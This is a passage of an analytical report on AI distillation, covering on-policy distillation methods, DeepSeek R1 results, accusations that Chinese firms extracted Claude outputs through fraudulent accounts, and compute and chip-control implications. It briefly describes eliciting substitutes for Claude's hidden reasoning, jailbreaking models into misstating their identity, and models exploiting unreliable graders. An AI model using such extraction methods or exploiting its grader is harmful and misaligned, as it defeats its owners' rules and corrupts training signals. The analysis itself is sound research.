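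The best teacher may therefore be a model closely related to the student. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that uses such teachers. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi used it for its MiMo-V2-Flash model. The developer fine-tunes a general model, makes several copies, and uses reinforcement learning to turn each copy into a specialist in a field such as mathematics or programming. The original general model then learns from the specialists. It attempts all kinds of problems, and the relevant specialist scores each attempt. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), the makers of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 have also adopted this approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training its specialists from DeepSeek's own base model, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that there were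 more than ten of these specialists.

When a Chinese technical report mentions "distillation", it often means that a company trained one of its own models on the outputs of another, which doesn't violate any other company's terms of service. The specialist models may still have learned from an American model, if the developer fine-tuned them on that model's answers before reinforcement learning.

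Ma and colleagues also ran a comparison that shows roughly what an outsider loses by having only text. They trained one student on its teachers' written solutions, and trained another by having the same teachers score its own attempts, which is called on-policy distillation. On a software engineering test, the students began at 35.8% and the specialist teacher scored 51.2%. Learning from text closed about 65% of that gap, and on-policy distillation closed about 95%. For following instructions, text alone was enough to match the teacher. Learning from text therefore seems to lose most on long tasks where an early mistake can ruin the rest, although the experiment used a small model and closely related teachers.

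### What DeepSeek's students learned

The best-known measurements of what text can transfer come from DeepSeek, which in January 2025 distilled its own R1 into smaller open-weight models. It fine-tuned the smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of which included R1's reasoning. It didn't use reinforcement learning on them, though it thought this could have improved them substantially. R1 and the tests are now old, but the comparisons between the models remain useful. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

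| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Distillation | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Distillation | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Distillation | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Distillation | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
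| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | For comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

R1 has 671 billion parameters (another name for weights), about 21 times as many as the largest Qwen student, but the student came within about seven points of R1's score on AIME. The ratio somewhat overstates the difference in size, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token.

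DeepSeek also tested whether the student could have done as well without a teacher. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter base with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, more than 25 points below the distilled version. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares the two methods on that base with much less data. The student was trained only on R1's solutions to 920 problems (every AIME question from 1983 to 2023), and distillation could still outperform reinforcement learning.

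R1's own abilities came from reinforcement learning, so these results are weaker evidence for the greatest fears about copying than they seem. An earlier version, R1-Zero, learned by trial and error without worked examples, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The same approach failed on DeepSeek's smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning on a strong base model produced the skill, and distillation then passed it, with relatively little compute, to models that would have struggled to develop it on their own. DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion, adding that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

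R1-Zero's base model was trained on a great deal of web text, including reasoning written by other models, so it may have learned some of its reasoning from them. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. With reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. So a model can learn to reason this way without a teacher, though the newer 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% after being trained to imitate R1.

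### Why imitation works better than it did in 2023

Researchers used to be more sceptical of distillation from text. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse, however many conversations they trained on. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but were often wrong. For example, when asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the best of them gave a tidy list of differences that was completely inaccurate.

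*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* reports that a student model trained only on ChatGPT's answers to one type of factual question came close to ChatGPT on that type. The paper concluded that distilling a specific behaviour was far more feasible than matching a model's overall abilities, and that imitation could save the work of writing training examples if the base model was good enough.

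Since then developers have come much closer to meeting those conditions. Base models are stronger. Developers can now use reasoning traces, which show the student a method it can apply to new problems, whereas chat transcripts mostly show what an answer should look like. They also choose problems whose answers they can check, which lets them discard confident mistakes. DeepSeek's results are therefore more consistent with the 2023 paper than they first appear, because a strong base model learned a fairly specific skill from a very large number of good examples.

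### What stays with the teacher

A student model's size limits how much it can learn from its teacher. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, uses the R1 figures to make this point. Its author would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. A single high score can also be misleading. The smallest Qwen student beat both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AIME, but it scored 33.8% on the four-option multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would average 25%.

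Knowledge transfers less easily than technique. A trace can show how to check a calculation, but it contains only the facts needed for that problem. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it believes are distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. A developer can ask the teacher for more facts, but it has to know what to ask about. Gudibande and colleagues thought that to match ChatGPT broadly in 2023, a weak base model would need a collection of answers much closer in size to the text used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

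Gains also shrink as the student trains on more answers. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter student on a teacher's solutions to 400,000 problems, and the student scored 60% on AIME. Extending the trend, the lab estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million problems.

According to Lambert, the leading open projects have struggled to switch their training recipes to the strongest models, and the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. In Thinking Machines Lab's on-policy experiments, an 8-billion-parameter teacher did slightly better than a 32-billion-parameter one. The likely reason is that a student learns more easily from reasoning close to its own. If so, American companies that guard only their newest models may be less protected than they expect, because a copyist could do well with an older one.

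A copyist can't learn the design of the teacher's network, the software that coordinates thousands of chips, or the environments and checkers its owner built for reinforcement learning, because none of these appear in the model's answers. It also can't copy a model that the owner keeps for internal use. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, which would make it hard for others to keep up through distillation.

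### Does reinforcement learning make distillation less important?

In August 2026 Lambert argued that distillation is "becoming less impactful" because the initial fine-tuning on a teacher's answers now accounts for less of a model's improvement over its base. It accounted for much of that improvement when developers did little reinforcement learning. They now do much more reinforcement learning and follow it with steps such as learning from several specialists.

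Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, reached much the same view in June. He describes distilled data as mostly a "cold start" that prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which makes the big improvements. He says that training on another model's attempts during reinforcement learning does harm. In his experience, the real obstacles are a lack of varied exercises, unreliable checkers and the engineering needed to run the training, all of which developers have to deal with themselves. Zyphra also trains on the outputs of other companies' models, so he knows the practice at first hand but has a reason to defend it.

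Current training methods broadly support these claims. DeepSeek-V4's specialist models go through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning before they are used as teachers. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) combines the two kinds of feedback in one formula, where each token's score is the specialist teacher's rating plus a weighted reward for whether the whole attempt succeeded. An American API can supply neither the teacher's ratings nor the student's attempts.

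But a small share of the final score can still matter a great deal if everything else depends on it. The method that DeepSeek used for R1 shows why. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Suppose a model in an unfamiliar field succeeds once in a thousand attempts. It will then have at least one success to learn from on fewer than 2% of questions. If a set of good worked examples raises its success rate to just 5%, that figure jumps to about 56%. The examples have added only five points to its score, but reinforcement learning can now start working.

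Beren accepts that reinforcement learning needs some initial success but says that getting it is rarely the obstacle. A developer can have the model try many times, train it on the rare attempts that work, and repeat. He concedes that this wastes some computing power, which matters more to a company short of chips. It would also be slow in a field where successes are very rare.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, on-policy distillation mostly strengthens what the student already writes occasionally, while fine-tuning on the teacher's text can introduce things the student would never have written. The teacher's text, which is the one thing an API sells, is therefore most useful at the start of training.

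Distillation should also remain useful for tasks that have no reliable automatic grader. DeepSeek found reinforcement learning hard to scale for tasks such as writing, because a model can learn to exploit an unreliable grader. For these tasks, DeepSeek used human-written examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. A teacher model's answers are an obvious and cheaper substitute for those examples.

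Lambert concedes the point about new fields. His example is CritPt, a set of advanced physics problems on which American companies were far ahead in August. A developer could collect some prompts, have a frontier model answer them and use the answers for a first round of fine-tuning. He thinks this would probably be very useful, but the developer's model would still be far from performing as well as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. His claim therefore holds up well for mathematics and ordinary coding, where developers have plenty of exercises and their models already succeed often enough to learn from their own attempts, but it is weaker for tasks that models can barely do.

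That edge remained in November, when the developers of a new family of open models published *K2-Horizon* (2026). Their largest model came first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and multi-step work with tools, but the closed frontier models scored substantially higher on CritPt. This suggests that a good teacher would still help most on problems like CritPt's, though it doesn't prove that copying the closed models' answers would have closed the gap. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, was far ahead of every other open-weight model on CritPt, so the next developer to try advanced physics may not need an American teacher to get started.

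## How much Chinese progress rests on American models

There is strong evidence, some of it from Chinese researchers, that Chinese developers took answers from American models in bulk and against the owners' rules. There is little evidence of how much this improved their own models. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American answers, but only the Chinese companies could do that.

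### What Anthropic counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter of 10 June, seen by Reuters, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. The table also draws on *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank.

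| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe versions of sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, work with tools |
| Alibaba-affiliated operators | Over 28.8 million | Multi-step reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

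DeepSeek sent the fewest requests, but they are the most revealing. In some, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek a substitute for Claude's hidden reasoning trace. In others, it asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects.

Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it relied on request data and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check any of this, but Anthropic would be taking a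 large risk by inventing such specific details. The claim about Alibaba is vaguer, since "affiliated" operators could be employees, contractors or a reseller with one big customer.

The totals are also an unreliable measure of how much training data Chinese companies obtained, because resellers mix different customers' requests and not every request was for training. For example, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its own software, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. That also breaks Anthropic's rules, but it is closer to ordinary use of the tool than to distillation.

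Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the letter. None of the six companies named in the agencies' September advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

### What the American agencies added

On 8 September 2026 the three agencies backed the accusations and extended them to StepFun and Z.AI in an unusually detailed advisory, AA26-251A. The entry for Z.AI below follows the summary in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

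| Company | When | American models | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Training data for V3 and R1, including reasoning, legal work and writing |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, GPT-4o for Kimi K2, and many others | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, images and characters |
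| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering in its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and multi-step tasks in its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies went further than Anthropic had, calling distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is better evidence of how much the companies wanted the answers than of how much the answers helped. Some entries on the lists are also odd. Moonshot's, for example, includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed a fake account to use it.

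The agencies also said that the best-known number in this field, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and not the research before it. SecureWorld points out, however, that the agencies offered no accounting of their own. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude ran to 25,000 tokens, at a price of $15 per million, they would have cost only about $56,000 in total. But DeepSeek may have saved the far larger sum that American companies had spent on making a model able to give those answers.

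The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". They inferred that the government probably knew about the campaigns, but did not accuse it of ordering them.

China's government responded on the companies' behalf. After the advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited Chinese progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry had responded at greater length on 27 July, when Washington was threatening sanctions over Kimi K3. In its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the spokesperson said that the accusations lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also argued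 that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be the result of copying, a claim that can be checked against release dates.

### Chinese papers and confused models

Chinese researchers' publications about their own work are the best source of evidence that doesn't depend on American accusers. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the material.

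Besides the Shanghai Jiao Tong University project with o1, Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese. The researchers refined and scored the answers and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to organise such teams. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

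These papers leave little doubt that the practice is common and fairly open. They provide much less evidence about the models that worry Washington, because most of the student models were small and most of the teachers were OpenAI models well behind the frontier. Reuters also found no government document directing companies to distil American models. Beijing's guidance encourages distillation in general, as a way to get cheap AI into factories.

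People also point to Chinese models that introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Lambert thinks this comes from distillation. A student model trained to predict a teacher model's text picks up clusters of words that recur in it, including the teacher's name. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Lee, Zhou and colleagues tried to use such slips to measure distillation. They used jailbreaks to make models contradict what their developers had told them about their identity, and separately compared the models' answers with those of a GPT model. Most well-known models showed strong signs of distillation. The exceptions were Claude, Gemini and Doubao, which is made by the Chinese company ByteDance.

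But the same researchers found stronger signs in base models than in models that had gone through later training. Base models learn mainly from web text, which has contained many chatbot answers since 2023. A model can therefore pick up ChatGPT's name even if its developer never sent ChatGPT a question.

American models also misidentify themselves. Users reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 had called itself Qwen, according to *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, though the article is anonymous and weak evidence. It suggests two mundane explanations, muddled Chinese-language training data and resellers who charge for Claude but send the request to Qwen. Similar problems could also explain why a Chinese model identifies itself as an American one. Even when distillation does cause the mistake, it doesn't show whether the student model learned from a thousand answers or a billion.

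### Could this teacher have taught this student?

The agencies listed twelve American models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1. Release dates recorded by Epoch AI show that most of the twelve came out after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1, so those American models could only have helped train later versions.

| DeepSeek release | Date | Teachers on the agencies' list that had newly come out |
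|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | None |
| V3 update | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 (24 February) |
| R1 update | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews (March and April), Claude Sonnet 4 (22 May) |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4 (9 July), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), GPT-5 (7 August) |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) |

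The list also has a "GPT-4 Mini" and a "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI never used. If the first means GPT-4o mini, that model came out in July 2024, early enough to be used for V3 and R1 as well. The agencies say the collecting took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, which can't be right for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agencies may have meant the whole V3 and R1 line, including updates, or been careless.

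This matters most for the original R1, whose great strength was long reasoning. The listed teachers available at the time, such as GPT-4o, were bad at it, so the list as it stands doesn't explain how R1 learned to reason. The obvious candidate is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024, but it isn't on the list. The list may be incomplete, since OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning traces from its API, according to Interconnects.

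Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September, the agencies repeated the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Fable and called the amount of data significant.

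Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by an anonymous blogger (scaling01, 2026). For 18 of those days, the American government's June order barred foreigners from using Fable, though a company working through fake accounts might have ignored it. Moonshot could have collected plenty of Fable's answers in the remaining time, since MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its traffic. Using the answers takes longer, because it requires filtering, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lambert concluded that Fable probably had no impact on K3 or on Z.AI's GLM-5.2.

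The official claim and Lambert's can both be true, because Moonshot may have collected a lot of Fable data but put little of it into K3 before release. China's Commerce Ministry is right that a short interval counts against copying, but only from the newest model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also on Moonshot's list, had been out for more than nine months when K3 appeared.

### How far behind Chinese models are

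Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's ability, so a model gains little by doing well on easy tests. From 2023 every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

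The gap in points has varied considerably. On SCSP's approximate reading, it fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. A later comparison scored Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. The blogger scaling01 calculated lower scores for both models but nearly the same gap, and put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. That lag is shorter than average but within the range since 2023, so K3's result on this index was good for China but not unprecedented.

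The gap between Chinese and American models mostly didn't narrow as copying grew, as it should have if copying drove Chinese progress. The biggest fall, from 26 points to 3, came almost entirely before the earliest campaign that the agencies have dated, in late 2024. In the second half of 2025, when the agencies say Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun were all taking answers from American models, the best Chinese scores barely changed. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1 in November and DeepSeek's V3.2 144.6 in December. Over the same months, the best American score rose from about 147 to 154.

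This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Chinese developers may have trained models on ChatGPT's answers long before late 2024 without US officials tracking it. Answers collected in late 2025 would also take months to reach a finished model, so their effect might only show in 2026, when the gap did narrow.

K3 shows how hard it is to separate the causes of Chinese progress. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and bigger models are usually better. Moonshot also developed a new way for a network's layers to draw on the output of earlier layers, which matched the ordinary design with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot could not have learned this from Claude's answers. If K3 also trained on millions of those answers, its benchmark score combines the effects of size, design and distillation,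 and the score can't show how much each contributed. SCSP, which wants tougher measures against distillation, concedes that benchmark data alone cannot separate Chinese engineering from copying.

K3's results on particular skills offer a little evidence of how much it relied on American models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives more than half its weight to coding and multi-step tasks, K3 scored 57, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 put the lag there at one to two months. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. So K3 was closest to the American models in coding and multi-step tasks, the skills that Anthropic says Moonshot was collecting.

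We would expect this pattern if copying worked, but also without any copying, because customers pay for coding and tool use, and reinforcement learning improves these skills most easily. Copying alone also doesn't easily explain why K3 beat Fable, the model it supposedly learned from, on WebDev Arena, where models compete to build attractive web pages.

The public scores also somewhat overstate how Chinese developers compare with American ones. American companies have kept some of their strongest models from general release, and an index of publicly available models leaves those out.

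### The main reason or one factor among several

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and none is neutral. Toner and Lambert have less reason to defend Chinese companies, but their views are much closer to those of the two people familiar with the developers than to the official's.

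Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next big model and were probably the work of a small team. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for the open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens.

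Lambert may be too quick to dismiss DeepSeek's share, because a few hundred thousand judgments were enough to train the grader that DeepSeek built for R1. He was also writing before the accusation against Alibaba. On his assumptions, the 28.8 million exchanges alleged there would come to between 290 and 720 billion tokens, more than Moonshot's and MiniMax's combined. Much of that would be repetition, because a model working on a long programming task rereads the same files at every step. Even so, 640,000 exchanges a day is too many for a side experiment.

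Nobody has shown that data from American models mattered more than the Chinese developers' own base models and reinforcement learning. The public evidence is consistent with the data saving developers substantial time and money, especially in coding and tool use. It doesn't support the claim that copying is the main reason Chinese models are close to American ones. The American government has offered almost no evidence for the years before 2025, when Chinese models did most of their catching up.

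Chinese developers can also use American models' answers without depending on them. The investor Kevin Xu visited most of the leading Chinese developers, including the three that Anthropic first accused. He reports in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026) that they distil mainly because they are short of good data. American developers can buy it from companies like Scale and Mercor, which pay engineers and consultants to write and grade examples. China has almost no such industry, and one team told him that the local suppliers it had tried weren't good enough to be worth using.

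Xu doesn't think this is hard to fix. A data industry needs little capital and no secret technology, so if Chinese developers could no longer get answers from American models, somebody in China would start selling Chinese ones. Beren made the same point in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that China has plenty of experts who could write the examples, but developers prefer to distil because people are slow, expensive and annoying to organise. If they are right, losing Claude would set Chinese developers back only temporarily.

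Xu expected it to hurt independent companies like Moonshot most, because developers inside large technology groups can use data from the rest of the business. He noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large groups distilling. He published this on 16 June, and Anthropic's letter about Alibaba is dated 10 June. By Xu's reasoning, Alibaba should have needed Claude less than almost any other developer, because its shopping and cloud businesses produce so much data. If Anthropic is right, Alibaba took more from Claude than the other three companies combined.

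## Whether copying replaces advanced chips

Anthropic argues both that distillation undermines the chip controls and that it strengthens the case for them, because copying at scale needs advanced chips. Both claims could be true, even though restricting chips should matter less if copying replaces them. Developers use chips for several different jobs, and copying could greatly reduce the computing needed for some of them without reducing it for the rest. The extent to which copying replaces chips therefore depends on which jobs it affects and how much of the total computing they make up.

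### The cost of training on copied answers

Engineers estimate the computing needed for training with a simple rule:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

$C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and $D$ the number of tokens it trains on. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

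DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The table covers a hypothetical model like V3 whose developer also had the answers that MiniMax took from Claude, which Epoch AI roughly estimates at 100 billion tokens. It converts the operations into hours on an H100, an advanced Nvidia chip from 2022, assuming that the chip runs at a quarter of its top speed and rents for $2 an hour. Both figures are within the ranges used in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

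| Stage | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 million | $7.4 million |
| Training on copied answers | 100 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 | 25,000 | $50,000 |

Training on the copied answers takes about 0.7% as much computing as pre-training. The real figure would be higher, because developers try several mixtures of data and often train on the same answers more than once, but even ten times as much would be less than 7% of pre-training. Copying can also take much less computing. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Training a student model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens would take fewer than 900 chip-hours.

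Anthropic's claim that copying needs advanced chips is weak if taken literally, because training on stolen answers needs so few chips that no realistic hardware control could prevent it. The claim is much stronger if it refers to everything else a developer needs before the answers are useful.

### What still needs chips

The base model is the biggest item in the example. A developer can avoid training one by downloading somebody else's, as the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers did with Qwen. This helps a small company or a university, but it doesn't help China as a whole unless the base model is foreign, because Alibaba, a Chinese company, needed chips to train Qwen.

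Experiments cost more than the final training run. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with their spending on the final training runs for their released models. They used estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and the documents that MiniMax and Z.AI published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
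|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.AI | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on testing ideas at different scales, generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. Copying should reduce some of this spending. Answers bought from Claude are synthetic data that the developer didn't have to generate, and a company that follows the leaders can skip ideas they have already abandoned. A copyist should therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.AI doesn't. Even MiniMax's result depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, and its share falls to about 12% without the cost of training them. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive.

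Reinforcement learning needs chips because the student model has to generate its own attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, for a total of eight, compared with six for a copied token. Denain and Wu also assume that chips do less useful work per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, which increases the chip time needed.

Serving users also takes computing power. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing 300 billion tokens for customers takes as much computing as training the model on 100 billion copied tokens, and writing about 44 trillion takes as much as pre-training did. A popular model can therefore need more chips after its release than before. Developers also use their models for their own research. Epoch AI expects American companies to gain an increasing advantage from running more copies of the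 best models on their research, which would widen their lead even if the difference in chips stayed the same.

### How much compute copying saves

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI concluded that distillation might let a developer get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If distillation cut the compute needed to a third, for example, a roughly tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a little over threefold.

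The evidence for this estimate is thin, as the essay admits. It rests on three comparisons:

- When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the students reached a given score on science questions with several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models. On a mathematics test, the saving was a hundredfold or more. Such a large difference between two tests suggests that neither is a good guide to a model's general ability.
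- The open model Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is the most that distillation could have contributed.
- OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, judging by how fast they run. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but on some tests the mini models are much worse.

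One of these figures measures pre-training compute, another tokens and the third parameters. None directly shows how much a company would save on its total computing bill. The models they describe were already old by the end of 2026, and developers have since shifted much of their effort to reinforcement learning.

Denain and Wu's figures suggest why a tenfold saving would be so hard to reach. If copying let MiniMax skip half of the R&D computing it does outside the final runs, its total computing bill would fall by about 39%, a 1.6-fold saving. A tenfold saving would require cutting the bill by 90%, including most of the cost of the final runs. A saving of several times is possible only if copying also lets the developer use a smaller base model.

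Distillation helps American companies as well as Chinese ones. American companies distil their own largest models into cheaper ones, and they don't have to get past anyone's defences to do it. Epoch AI argues that a technique helps a follower catch up only if it saves the follower more than the leader.

The tenfold gap, however, applies more to start-ups than to Alibaba, which plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compared this with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft invested in 2025 alone. He attributed the start-ups' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. Some of the gap would therefore remain if Washington lifted the controls, and Anthropic tends to leave this out of its case.

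With those qualifications, both of Anthropic's claims are reasonable. Copying probably weakens export controls by letting a developer do some work with one chip that would otherwise take several. The developer still needs many chips, and a company with more chips can get more out of the same stolen answers.

### What the chip rules forbid

The terms on which Nvidia could sell to China changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Most were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had made weaker than its best chips to stay under the American limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, which froze the orders. Jensen Huang lobbied President Trump, warning that Nvidia would lose $5.5 billion, and in July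 the company announced it would get licences to resume sales.

In January 2026 the government went further and made it possible to license exports to China of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip than the H20. Until then, officials had refused such licences by default, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chips and that making more for China won't take factory capacity away from American customers, according to the Federal Register. The buyer must show adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. President Trump also imposed a 25% duty on chips of this kind that are made abroad and pass through the United States, according to Baker McKenzie. Officials still refuse by default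 requests to send the same chips to China from a third country.

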